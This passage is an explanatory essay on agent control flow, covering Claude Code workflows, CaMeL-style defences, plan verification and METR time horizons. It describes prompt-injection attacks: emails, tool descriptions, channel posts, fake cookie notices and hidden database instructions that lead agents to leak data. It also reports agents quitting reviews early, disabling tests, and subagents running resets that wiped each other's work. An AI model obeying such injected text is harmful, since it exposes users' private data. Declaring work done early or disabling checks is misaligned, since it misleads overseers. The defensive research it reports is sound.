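The obvious remedy is to give each patch its own copy of the code and keep only the winner's. The version control system Git supports this through worktrees, separate working folders that share one history. A losing patch that is left half-finished then doesn't affect the code that is kept. Wei's suggested substitute for `first_of`, in which all the candidates run to the end and a later step picks the best, would need separate copies for the same reason. But copies only help with things that a computer can duplicate. If two candidates each issued a refund, for example, the customer would receive both.

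### Dynamic workflows in Claude Code

Since late May 2026, Anthropic has offered a working version of the same idea in Claude Code, its coding agent. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes a JavaScript script, and a runtime runs it in the background. The script starts subagents, which are further instances of the model with their own contexts. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives a figure of tens to hundreds of subagents in a session.

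Claude Code could already start subagents without a script, but then the model decides turn by turn which one to start next, and their results go into its context. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that in a workflow, the script determines what runs next and stores the intermediate results in its own variables. Only the final answer goes into the main model's context. The script fixes the control flow only between subagents, because inside each one the model still chooses its tool calls turn by turn.

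In simplified form, a script that looks for missing login checks might read:

```
files = agent("List the files that handle web requests")

for each file in files, in parallel:
    findings.add(agent("Look for missing login checks", file))

return findings
```

When the model writes this script, it doesn't know how many files there are. In Graph Harness, a plan version has a fixed number of steps, so the planner would need a second version after seeing the list, unless it put the whole search into one step. A workflow script can also repeat a step until a condition is met, for example fixing reported errors until a checker passes or two rounds make no progress. Such a script is closer to the programs that Qi and colleagues recommend, with the model writing the program.

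With this freedom, a faulty script might never stop. A graph without cycles has a known number of steps, but the workflow runtime needs an external limit of 1,000 subagents per run. By default, it also runs at most 16 at a time.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by two engineers who work on Claude Code, names three failures that workflows are meant to reduce. They occur when one model plans and carries out a long task in a single context:

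- **Agentic laziness:** the model stops early and declares the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.
- **Self-preferential bias:** the model favors its own findings when it has to check them.
- **Goal drift:** the model gradually loses track of the original goal, especially after the software has summarized a long context and dropped details such as a prohibition.

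The post gives no measurements of how much workflows help. Its argument is strongest for laziness, because a loop in code goes through all 50 items even if the model would have stopped early. Each subagent can still do a careless job on its item, and some items can be lost. A subagent that fails on every attempt returns an empty result, and the sample script in Anthropic's documentation removes empty results before returning the rest. A review of 50 items could therefore return 48 findings with no warning, unless the script also counts them.

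To counter self-preferential bias, a workflow can send each finding to a separate subagent to refute. That subagent doesn't see the reasoning behind the finding, but it is often the same model and may have the same blind spots. To counter goal drift, the workflow gives each subagent a short task and keeps the overall plan in the script, where summaries can't alter it.

#### How a run resumes

The runtime saves the result of every subagent. After an interruption, the user can relaunch the script, which runs again from the top but reuses the saved results of subagents that had finished. This depends on the fixed control flow, because the script must make the same calls in the same order each time. Anthropic therefore blocks functions that read the clock or produce random numbers.

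A relaunched script reuses saved results only up to the first failure or change. Suppose a script starts four subagents, A to D, in alphabetical order, and B fails. Relaunching the script reuses A's saved result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. Similarly, if a subagent's instructions have changed, that subagent and all later ones run again, whether the change came from an edit to the script or from an earlier result that came out differently.

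Running a subagent again takes more time and money, and it can repeat a side effect if the subagent does more than read files. The runtime also restarts a subagent that has stopped producing output, up to five times. The new attempt begins with the same instructions and no record of the old one, but any files the old attempt changed stay changed.

#### Hundreds of subagents in one code base

The largest public example is the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how about 50 workflows converted the code in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

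The main workflow gave each of 1,448 files to a subagent. The tasks were nominally independent, but all the subagents worked in the same folder. About two minutes in, one subagent ran a git command that sets aside every uncommitted change in the folder, including the other subagents' work. Another ran the command that restores them, and then one of the subagents ran a reset, which discards uncommitted changes.

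The subagents collided in the folder they shared, which wasn't in the plan. The plan wasn't missing a dependency in the usual sense, since no file had to wait for another. A scheduler that uses a dependency graph to decide which tasks can run in parallel would also have started them together.

Giving every subagent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the model add an instruction to the workflow that banned commands that could discard another subagent's work. He later split the work across four worktrees, but the 16 subagents in each still shared a folder, and only that instruction in their prompts protected their work from one another. It seems to have been enough. Anthropic reports that 99.8% of the existing tests passed in the converted version, which was roughly 750,000 lines of Rust.

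The model also planned more than once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and asking the model to change the scripts when something went wrong. Anthropic now recommends worktrees for parallel tasks that touch the same files.

#### Reading the script before it runs

Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and the full script before a run starts. In manual mode, it asks for approval before every run unless the user has waived this for a saved workflow. In automatic mode, it asks only before the first launch, and in some modes it never asks. It keeps each run's script in a file, so the user can compare it with an earlier one, much as Wei intends with plan versions.

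During a run, the user can stop it or answer a subagent's request for permission, but the script can't pause to ask for a decision. Anthropic advises users who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. The refund shop would need one workflow that ends after computing the refund and another that starts after the manager approves it.

The user's permission rules still apply to every tool call that a subagent makes. But a rule about order, such as "no payment without approval", is enforced automatically only if the user has built a gate for it. Otherwise, somebody has to notice that the approval is missing from the script, and a person who signs off on several scripts a day may not read them closely.

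## The view that a plan should be checked before any of it runs

A person who approves a workflow script may overlook a missing step. Software can check every line, but only against rules that somebody has written down. The computer scientist Erik Meijer argues in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) that agents should have to pass such a check before they act. The agent submits its plan as a program, and no tool runs until other software has confirmed that the program follows the rules. This is called static verification because the software examines the program without running it.

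### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer's main example is an assistant that can fetch and send email. A user asks it to summarize her inbox. One message contains an instruction for the assistant to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without mentioning this to the user. In an agent loop, this text enters the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data an agent reads as an instruction.

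Databases have a similar weakness when they run commands that attackers type into a form. The standard remedy is to keep commands strictly separate from input, and Meijer proposes the same for agents. The model writes the whole workflow from the user's request before any email arrives. The workflow fetches the messages, summarizes them, and returns the summary. A malicious message may still distort the summary, but the workflow has no step that sends mail, and the message can't add one because the workflow is already written.

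Writing the plan first doesn't protect against an attack that reaches the model during planning. For instance, the model reads the email tool's description to plan, and that description could contain an instruction to copy all mail to an outside address, which the plan would then include. Meijer therefore adds a check between planning and execution. One of his rules forbids any plan in which fetched mail can reach the body of a message to an address outside the company. Tools that search ordinary programs for security flaws can detect such a plan without running it.

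A gate in front of the email tool could enforce the same rule while the agent runs, and blocking the outgoing message would have prevented the leak. Meijer objects that by then the agent has already read private mail, but the user had asked it to. A better reason to check earlier is that stopping a run at the seventh step leaves the first six done, and somebody may have to undo them. A gate also can't make a later step happen, whereas a check on the whole plan can reject any plan in which a payment has no confirmation after it.

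The rules must be written carefully, as Meijer shows with a plan to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. A model might shorten the plan by deleting every file that ends in `.txt`. This plan passes if the rule requires only that the two files no longer exist afterwards. Such a rule lacks a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool's specification, requiring that files outside the pattern survive, and writes that the shortened plan then fails. But it still passes, because every `.txt` file matches the pattern. The task's specification needs its own frame condition, that every file except those two still exists.

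AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a later talk by Meijer, explains why the plan has to be a program whose steps software can examine. Postponing an action leaves time to check it, but the checker can't examine the steps if the action is code it can't look inside. Checking only the agent's final answer doesn't work either, because an agent can empty a bank account and then return a harmless sentence.

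The account sketches a small language in which a plan can read a file, delete a file or finish. The agent may run a plan only with a proof that it contains no deletion, whatever the files contain. The proof does not show whether the plan keeps the files confidential. It also would not protect the files if the component that runs the plan secretly deleted them during a read.

### A planner that never sees the data

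In 2025, Meijer acknowledged that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's work, though he expected it to help. Much of the evidence since then comes from CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the same year. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it divides the work:

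- A planner model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of emails, web pages or other outside data.
- A reader model looks at that data and returns a value, such as an email address. It can't call any tools.
- An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and records for every value where it came from and who may read it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a plan of three lines for an agent that has to tell Bob about a meeting. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

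```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Suppose an attacker posts in the channel, telling the agent to forward every message to the attacker. The plan doesn't change, because the planner wrote it without seeing the post, and the reader, which does see the post, has no tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

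The attacker could instead post a false notice that Bob has a new address. If the reader returns that address, the agent sends the message to the attacker. All three steps still run in the right order, because the attacker changed only a value. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in it.

CaMeL addresses the flaw through its interpreter's records, which show that the address came from the channel, where an attacker can post. If a rule allows messages only to trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the third line or asks the user to approve the address. But someone has to write and maintain such rules, and Willison warns that users who face many approval requests may start approving them all.

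False data can also decide which branch of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, then attacked the result with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan contained a branch for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's site. A rule about trusted values is hard to apply here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

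The interpreter can miss this kind of influence even when the tools have clear meanings. Suppose a plan starts with Alice as the recipient and changes this to Bob only if a web page meets some condition. If the page doesn't meet it, Alice remains the recipient, and that value may keep its trusted label even though the choice depended on the page. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in the interpreter, on which they built their own system.

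Their main concern is agents that give work to other agents. In one experiment, every agent used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch details of job applicants from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the second agent, whose planner treated the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

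Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending the request and the data separately, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none when the request and data were sent separately. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so they may be too weak to show how well the strongest models would resist an attacker who adapts.

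### The cost of planning without looking

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how CaMeL affects ordinary work. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, it lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The researchers had switched off all rules about data, so none of the drop came from blocked calls.

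Most of the failures arose because the planner had to fix the plan before it saw any results. Unlike an unprotected agent, an agent with a fixed plan could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one. In several other cases, an agent found no data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the program then used as if it were the data requested. These tests used groups of agents that had to pass work to each other, so a fixed plan might reduce a single agent's performance less.

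Operating a computer through its screen is harder to plan for than calling tools with known outputs. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison, plans for agents with ordinary tools averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Plans for operating a computer contained 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan dealt with situations that did not arise in a given run. The fixed plans also used 1.88 times as much text as the unprotected agent.

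The same researchers tested the version with fixed plans on the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The fixed-plan version solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 at least once in five attempts. The headline result, that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models, is based on the five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and the loss is probably smaller now, because results in these tests depended mostly on the quality of the planner.

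### From a plan to a counterexample

CaMeL checks each call against its rules only when the run reaches that call. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules concern the whole run. For example, an agent that handles security alerts might have to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so checking calls one at a time cannot catch the violation. Checking late also wastes time, because the agent may spend a long time analyzing an alert before it reaches a forbidden step.

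CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the plan between planning and execution. It turns the plan into a small mathematical model and searches every path through that model. The message to Bob goes through six stages:

1. The planner writes the three lines of code. No tool has run yet.
2. A parser turns the code into a syntax tree, which shows the function that each line calls, the arguments it receives, and the variable that stores the result.
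3. From the tree, the software builds a finite-state model. This one has five states: a start, one for each line, and an end. The software also labels each value with its origin. Fixed text in the plan counts as trusted, the output of outside tools as untrusted, and the reader's output as the least trusted of all. A value made from several others takes the label of the least trusted one.
4. Somebody has supplied a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time: **AG**(`call_send_direct_message` ⇒ `recipient_trusted`). **A** means "on every path" and **G** means "at every point". In plain words, the agent never sends a direct message unless the recipient's address comes from a trusted source.
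5. A model checker, an existing program named nuXmv, examines the states that the model can reach. The rule fails at the third line, where the agent sends a message and the address carries the reader's label.
6. The checker prints a counterexample, the path that leads to the violation: read the channel, extract the address, send the message to an untrusted recipient.

CaMeLoT can pass the counterexample back to the planner as a basis for a new plan.

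The checker rejects this plan even if nobody has attacked the channel, because an attacker could have supplied the address. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the planner could have copied it into the code as fixed text, and the plan would have passed.

The rule about tickets is a liveness property, and the same notation can express it with **F**, which means "eventually". The formula **AG**(`open_ticket` ⇒ **AF**(`resolve` ∨ `escalate`)) means that on every path, whenever the agent opens a ticket, it later resolves or escalates that ticket.

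### Why a safe plan can fail the check

A loop can run any number of times, but the model has to be finite. CaMeLoT therefore models a loop as a free choice between making another pass and leaving, without counting the passes.

Suppose a plan loops through a list of two computers to confirm that each is infected, then disconnects both. The real loop always runs twice. If the checker's model of the plan allows the loop to end before the first pass, the model contains a path on which the agent disconnects computers it never confirmed were infected. The checker will then reject this safe plan under a rule that requires confirmation first. If the model always allows another pass, it also contains a run that never leaves the loop. That run violates any rule that requires a step after the loop to happen eventually, unless the checker ignores endless loops.

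Branches cause similar trouble, because the model omits their conditions. Consider a refund program that tests the amount twice:

```
if refund > 0: ask_manager(refund)
if refund > 0: pay(customer, refund)
```

The two tests always agree in the code, but the model includes a path that skips the first line and runs the second, which makes the program seem able to pay without asking.

The extra paths make the check cautious about rules that must hold on every path. If such a rule holds throughout the model, it also holds on every real path, because the model includes them all. But the extra paths can make the check too lenient about rules that something must remain *possible*. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a request to look through recent transactions and change a password if any seem suspicious. They derive the rule that changing the password must still be possible after the agent has looked.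 A single path in the model that changes the password satisfies this rule, even if the condition for taking that path can never be true when the code runs.

When a check wrongly rejects a plan, the agent often only has to plan again. This seems reasonable when the alternative is stopping a long run near its end, but less so for a task of three short steps.

### What CaMeLoT accepted and rejected

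Nikolaou and colleagues first asked how many of CaMeL's rules a checker could apply before the run. Of 28 rules, CaMeLoT could express 22 in full and one in part. The rest depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those rules as the plan runs.

The researchers next ran both systems on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 and included no attacks.

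| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The task succeeded only with CaMeLoT's check | 9 |
| The task succeeded only with CaMeL's check | 7 |

The two systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks, excluding the 22 whose plans failed under both. In most of the disagreements, CaMeL blocked a plan because of facts that were available only once it was running.

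CaMeL on its own completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The test had no attackers, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked were attempts to do what the user had asked. A stronger planner would probably fix many of the 22 failures. It may help less with the 17 blocked plans, because some requests require data from a source that is untrusted under the rules. For example, the account number an agent needs to pay a bill may appear only in the bill.

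A second experiment tested rules that CaMeL can't express. The researchers wrote one safe plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers also got Claude Haiku 4.5 to write four unsafe plans, for example by asking it to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected those too. Since the same people wrote the rules and set up the violations, the experiment confirms that the method works as designed, but it can't show how often the method would catch mistakes in ordinary use.

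One of the seven rules requires every path to disconnect the suspect computer, which would also cause problems in a real office. A plan that first investigated the alert and left the computer connected after a false alarm would fail the check.

### Checking workflows that developers wrote

A similar check can find mistakes in control flow that developers write themselves. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts the graph of steps from programs in four common agent frameworks, so that nobody has to translate it by hand for a model checker. The software then looks for structural defects in the graph and checks it against temporal rules.

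Agentproof gives the example of an agent that sorts and answers email. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Replies to urgent mail still go out, so a test with urgent mail misses the mistake. Agentproof finds a step with no way forward and prints the path that leads to it.

Another check detects paths that bypass human approval. The software removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool. This works for a flowchart, in which one step follows another, but it would raise a false alarm on the refund graph, where the payment waits for both the identity check and the manager's approval. With the manager's step removed, an arrow still leads from the identity check to the payment, even though the payment could never start without that approval.

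Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. They wrote the workflows themselves and designed them to include typical defects. Five workflows had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no path reached, one had a wrongly marked branch, and one had a tool step without a declared tool. Ten workflows had no human step.

Every warning from the structural checks was correct, giving a precision of 1.0. The check that a workflow contains a human step had a precision of 0.75, but this figure leaves out the warnings that the researchers judged arguable. One of its ten warnings was false, so a precision of 0.75 implies that three were correct and six were arguable. The precision over all ten is therefore between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on how many of the arguable warnings count as correct. Whether a workflow needs a person depends on what the workflow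 does, and the graph doesn't contain that information.

The researchers also wrote 15 temporal rules, about actions such as deleting data and reviewing email, and could express all of them in Agentproof's rule language. As they admit, this is weak evidence that the language is rich enough, because the same team designed the language and chose the rules. Their comparison of the static check with 180 random runs was more useful. The static check found a path where an email draft didn't get the required human review, which the random runs missed because none of them took that path.

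In one framework, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would classify a step named `manager_review` as a model call. It can't check what a model writes inside a step, and its results no longer apply if a program changes its own graph during a run. Xavier and colleagues haven't yet tested it on workflows that other people wrote, so nobody knows how many real defects it would miss.

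### What a passed check proves

Passing a check proves that a model of the plan obeys the written rules. The agent is certain to behave as people want only if, in addition, every real run of the plan corresponds to a run of the model and the rules express what people want. The 22 AgentDojo plans that passed both systems but didn't do the task may have failed because nobody wrote the rule that mattered, or because software derived it incorrectly from the user's request.

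A real run can differ from the model by stopping early. CaMeLoT may prove that a plan closes every ticket it opens, but CaMeL still applies its own rules during the run and may block a call after a ticket is opened, which could leave the ticket open. A crash could do the same. The proof therefore covers only runs in which every step completes.

A rule can also differ from its description. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one of their rules as "Human approval before strong action", but the formula requires only that the agent has already called the tool that requests approval, not that anyone has granted it. Their safe plan requests approval and disconnects the computer on the next line without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool itself halts the run after a refusal, this plan would pass all seven rules and still disconnect the computer when the person said no. To rule this out,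 the model would have to track the answer as well as the call.

Agentproof has a rule called "Deploy approval" for workflows that put new software into use. Its formula requires an approval at some point *after* the deployment. By the published definition, the checker reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once without ever asking for approval would pass.

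## The view that the model should decide as it goes

Checking a plan before the run helps only if someone can already write a good one, and for many tasks nobody can until the work has begun. AWS's *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach* (2025) argues most firmly for letting the model plan as it works. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had written hundreds of lines of code to guide earlier models from one step to the next, but found that with newer models this code was "now getting in the way". Their toolkit, Strands Agents, gives the model a goal and some tools and by default lets it choose the steps. AWS compares this to hiring a skilled consultant, who needs clear objectives and background but no instructions for every move.

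### Work that reveals its own structure

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) recommends agent loops for open-ended problems, where developers can't predict the number of steps or "hardcode a fixed path". In programming, for example, the files that need changing depend on the fault. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, similarly describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

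AWS gives the example of diagnosing a slow application. The model starts with the system's performance figures, traces the delay to the database, and then examines the database queries, although nobody specified that sequence in advance. Strands also offers fixed graphs. If an analysis step in one of them turns out to need more research, the graph can't go back for it, but has to finish and perhaps start again.

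OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) objects to frameworks in which developers must draw every branch, loop and condition in advance. It says such graphs become "cumbersome" as the work gets more varied. It recommends expressing the logic in ordinary code instead, which is also what Qi and colleagues want. The objection is to drawing graphs, so it mostly doesn't apply to a program that branches on a model's answer.

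An unknown number of steps doesn't require a model in charge either. A program can loop, as workflow scripts do, and it can return from analysis to research whenever the analysis reveals a gap. But the developer must know what kinds of step may occur and which results should lead to each. In debugging, a developer can't always know this in advance. The third fix may reveal that the fault lies in another company's software. The sensible next step is then to write to that company, but if the program has no branch for that, it can only stop or pass the case to a person or a model. The strength of this argument depends on how often agents leave the paths a developer would have foreseen, and AWS doesn't say how often its agents did.

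### Correcting mistakes along the way

Anthropic considers it crucial for an agent to see the results of each step, which it calls "ground truth", so that the agent can judge its progress. AWS writes that when a call to an outside service fails, the model "reasons about alternatives", whereas a program can respond only in ways its developer foresaw. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a longer Anthropic guide circulating in 2026, also says that agents can recover from errors and adapt to intermediate results.

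Chen and colleagues reply that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. This conflicts with Anthropic's view less than it seems to, since Anthropic's ground truth is outside evidence. Both sides would expect an agent to correct itself when a failed test exposes the mistake, but they have little reason to expect it when the refund agent misreads the returns policy and computes $45 instead of $30. The payment goes through without an error, so the model gets no evidence that the amount is wrong.

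The evidence also has to reach the model in a usable form. *Agent Orchestration Explained*, by Comet, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, points out that a bare error code gives a model little to act on. A more useful message would say that the database connection failed and suggest checking the password or trying again in a few minutes.

Developers can also prevent a mistake with a small restriction in code, instead of relying on the model to notice the error and try again. Anthropic's own coding agent kept making errors with file paths after it had moved to a different folder, because the paths were relative to the old one. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the model, which still chose the steps, then used it without errors.

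### Whether long runs have to fail

Comet calls it a "mathematical reality" that small chances of failure compound over many steps. If this alone determined the outcome, an agent loop would almost always fail on long tasks. METR's time horizons provide a test, because METR runs models in agent loops such as ReAct, Claude Code and Codex.

METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

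*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for 80% success is shorter. With β = 1, for example, it would be a quarter of *h*.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Long runs can therefore succeed even when a model decides each step. Errors may still compound, but much more slowly. If the failure rate were constant, as Ord first assumed, half of the surviving runs would fail in each hour's worth of work at a one-hour horizon, compared with about 2.5% at a 27-hour horizon.

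METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the argument about self-correction, since the loop lets the model adapt to its mistakes.

In METR's tests, GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have given the same result six times in a row. Many of the failures must therefore have come from tasks the model couldn't do rather than from unlucky slips. Fixing the steps in a program prevents unlucky slips in choosing them, but it helps with a task the model can't do only if the developer knows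 the right steps.

#### How far the horizons can be trusted

The horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the older set of tasks contained few long ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

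Equal ratios don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A bigger problem for the dispute over control flow is that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how many steps they involve. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A 27-hour task may involve fewer decisions than its length suggests, so the horizon doesn't measure how often a model chooses the wrong step.

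Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success. By Naam's ratios, the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of this gap exists because the extrapolation is too high. METR's own 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so its figure for 80% must be lower.

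A fairer comparison with METR's horizon uses a success rate closer to 50%. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of that length are about a tenth of METR's horizon, but the share that the agents completed had doubled since March.

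Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

People who want the model in charge make their case for open-ended work, but the best evidence comes from tasks where software can check the answer, which is also where an agent can most easily discover its mistakes. It isn't clear that a fixed program would have done better, because knowing the order of the steps doesn't make a poor evaluation useful. METR's data refute the claim that long runs must fail, but METR ran no fixed programs for comparison, so the data don't show whether fixed programs fail less often than agents that decide as they go.

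### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent decades designing the features that programs would use to recognize objects, until neural networks that learned directly from pixels did better.

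Martin (2025) applies the lesson to agents. In 2024 Martin built a program that researched questions on the web. A model divided the request into sections, several workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the program joined them together. The program avoided tool calls because models at the time made them unreliably.

Within months, models had become good at calling tools, but the program couldn't use this ability. The program also divided every question into sections, even when that was a poor way to research it, and the reports were sometimes disjointed because no worker saw the others' text. Martin then gave agents control of the research but still had each one write its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed. The third version fixed this by gathering all the material first and then writing the whole report in a single step. It scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research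 agents, which put it in the top ten.

Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The third version still has a fixed order, with the writing always last. Replacing a bad fixed structure with a better one fixed the disjointed reports, while giving the model more control let it choose tools and plan the research.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models". Its examples include retry policies, loops that plan and then execute, and lists of the tools an agent may call. It also predicts that teams that treat this code as permanent will spend a year removing it.

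That list mixes code written for different reasons. Martin's program avoided tool calls because models were bad at them, and the restriction served no purpose once models improved. The refund shop requires a manager's approval because it wants a person to answer for the money. A better model might compute fairer refunds, but the shop would have no more reason to drop that requirement. The bitter lesson applies to code that makes up for a model's weakness, but hardly to code that records what the model is allowed to do.

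Sutton argued against structure that people build by hand, so his argument doesn't count against all fixed control flow. When a model writes the script, as in Claude Code's dynamic workflows, a better model can write a better script, and a program can still fix the order of the steps once the run begins.

*Agent Harness Engineering* defends even the code that makes up for a model's weaknesses. It argues that most of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do is a "harness gap", and recommends turning every mistake into a rule. If an agent disables a test and the change slips through, the developer adds an instruction against it and a script that searches each change for disabled tests. The developer removes a rule only once a capable model has made it redundant.

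Experience at Anthropic partly supports each side. One of its engineers reports that prompts and harness design raised Claude's performance on web design and long coding tasks well above the baseline before the gains levelled off in both. The engineer then tried adding structure by having one agent produce work and another grade it. Chen and colleagues consider it unsettled how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

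Martin advises developers to reconsider their structure as models improve and to make it easy to remove. Raykar (2025) gives the same advice for tasks a model may soon master, but accepts more permanent structure for jobs that need neither repeated actions nor deep thought, such as matching similar address records.

### Noticing that something is wrong

OpenAI says that when something fails, an agent can halt and "transfer control back to the user". Anthropic describes agents that pause to ask a person for advice when they meet an obstacle. A fixed pipeline stops only for problems that someone wrote a check for in advance. OpenAI compares a set of rules for detecting payment fraud to a checklist, and an agent to an experienced investigator who notices suspicious activity even when it breaks no rule.

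Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund because a parcel never came. While the request waits for the manager, the customer writes again to say it has arrived. The refund program has no step that reads new messages, so it pays as soon as the manager approves. A model that saw the second message before paying would probably stop and ask.

Both companies describe what agents can do, but not how often they do it. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the agents that returned data for the wrong machine carried on despite an obvious reason to stop. The program around them didn't stop either, so the failure counts against both designs.

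A developer can also let the model stop a run without letting it choose the steps. Before the payment, the program could give the model all the messages so far and have it check for anything that looks wrong. If the model flags a problem, the program hands the case to a colleague. This can't break a safety property such as "no payment without approval", because a run with no bad events still has none if it is cut short. It can break a liveness property, since a model that flags too many cases may leave honest customers waiting.

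The compromise provides part of the benefit that OpenAI describes, because the model can object only to what the program shows it. The developer has to remember to include new messages. In an agent loop, the model could decide to look for them itself.

### What each side concedes

AWS accepts fixed workflows for compliance requirements and well-defined business processes, such as a financial analysis that must pass a risk assessment and a regulatory review before anyone makes a recommendation. It still holds that the model should generally decide as it goes. In July 2026 the project's website still carried AWS's *Introducing Strands Agents, an Open Source AI Agents SDK*, which presents the toolkit as "model-driven".

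OpenAI advises developers to confirm that a task involves difficult judgments, unmanageable rules or a lot of free text before they build an agent. Otherwise, "a deterministic solution may suffice". Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works and prefers predefined paths for well-defined tasks. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and it advises developers to test them extensively in isolated environments. Qi and colleagues, who favor fixing the control flow in code, concede that letting the model decide can suit exploratory work.

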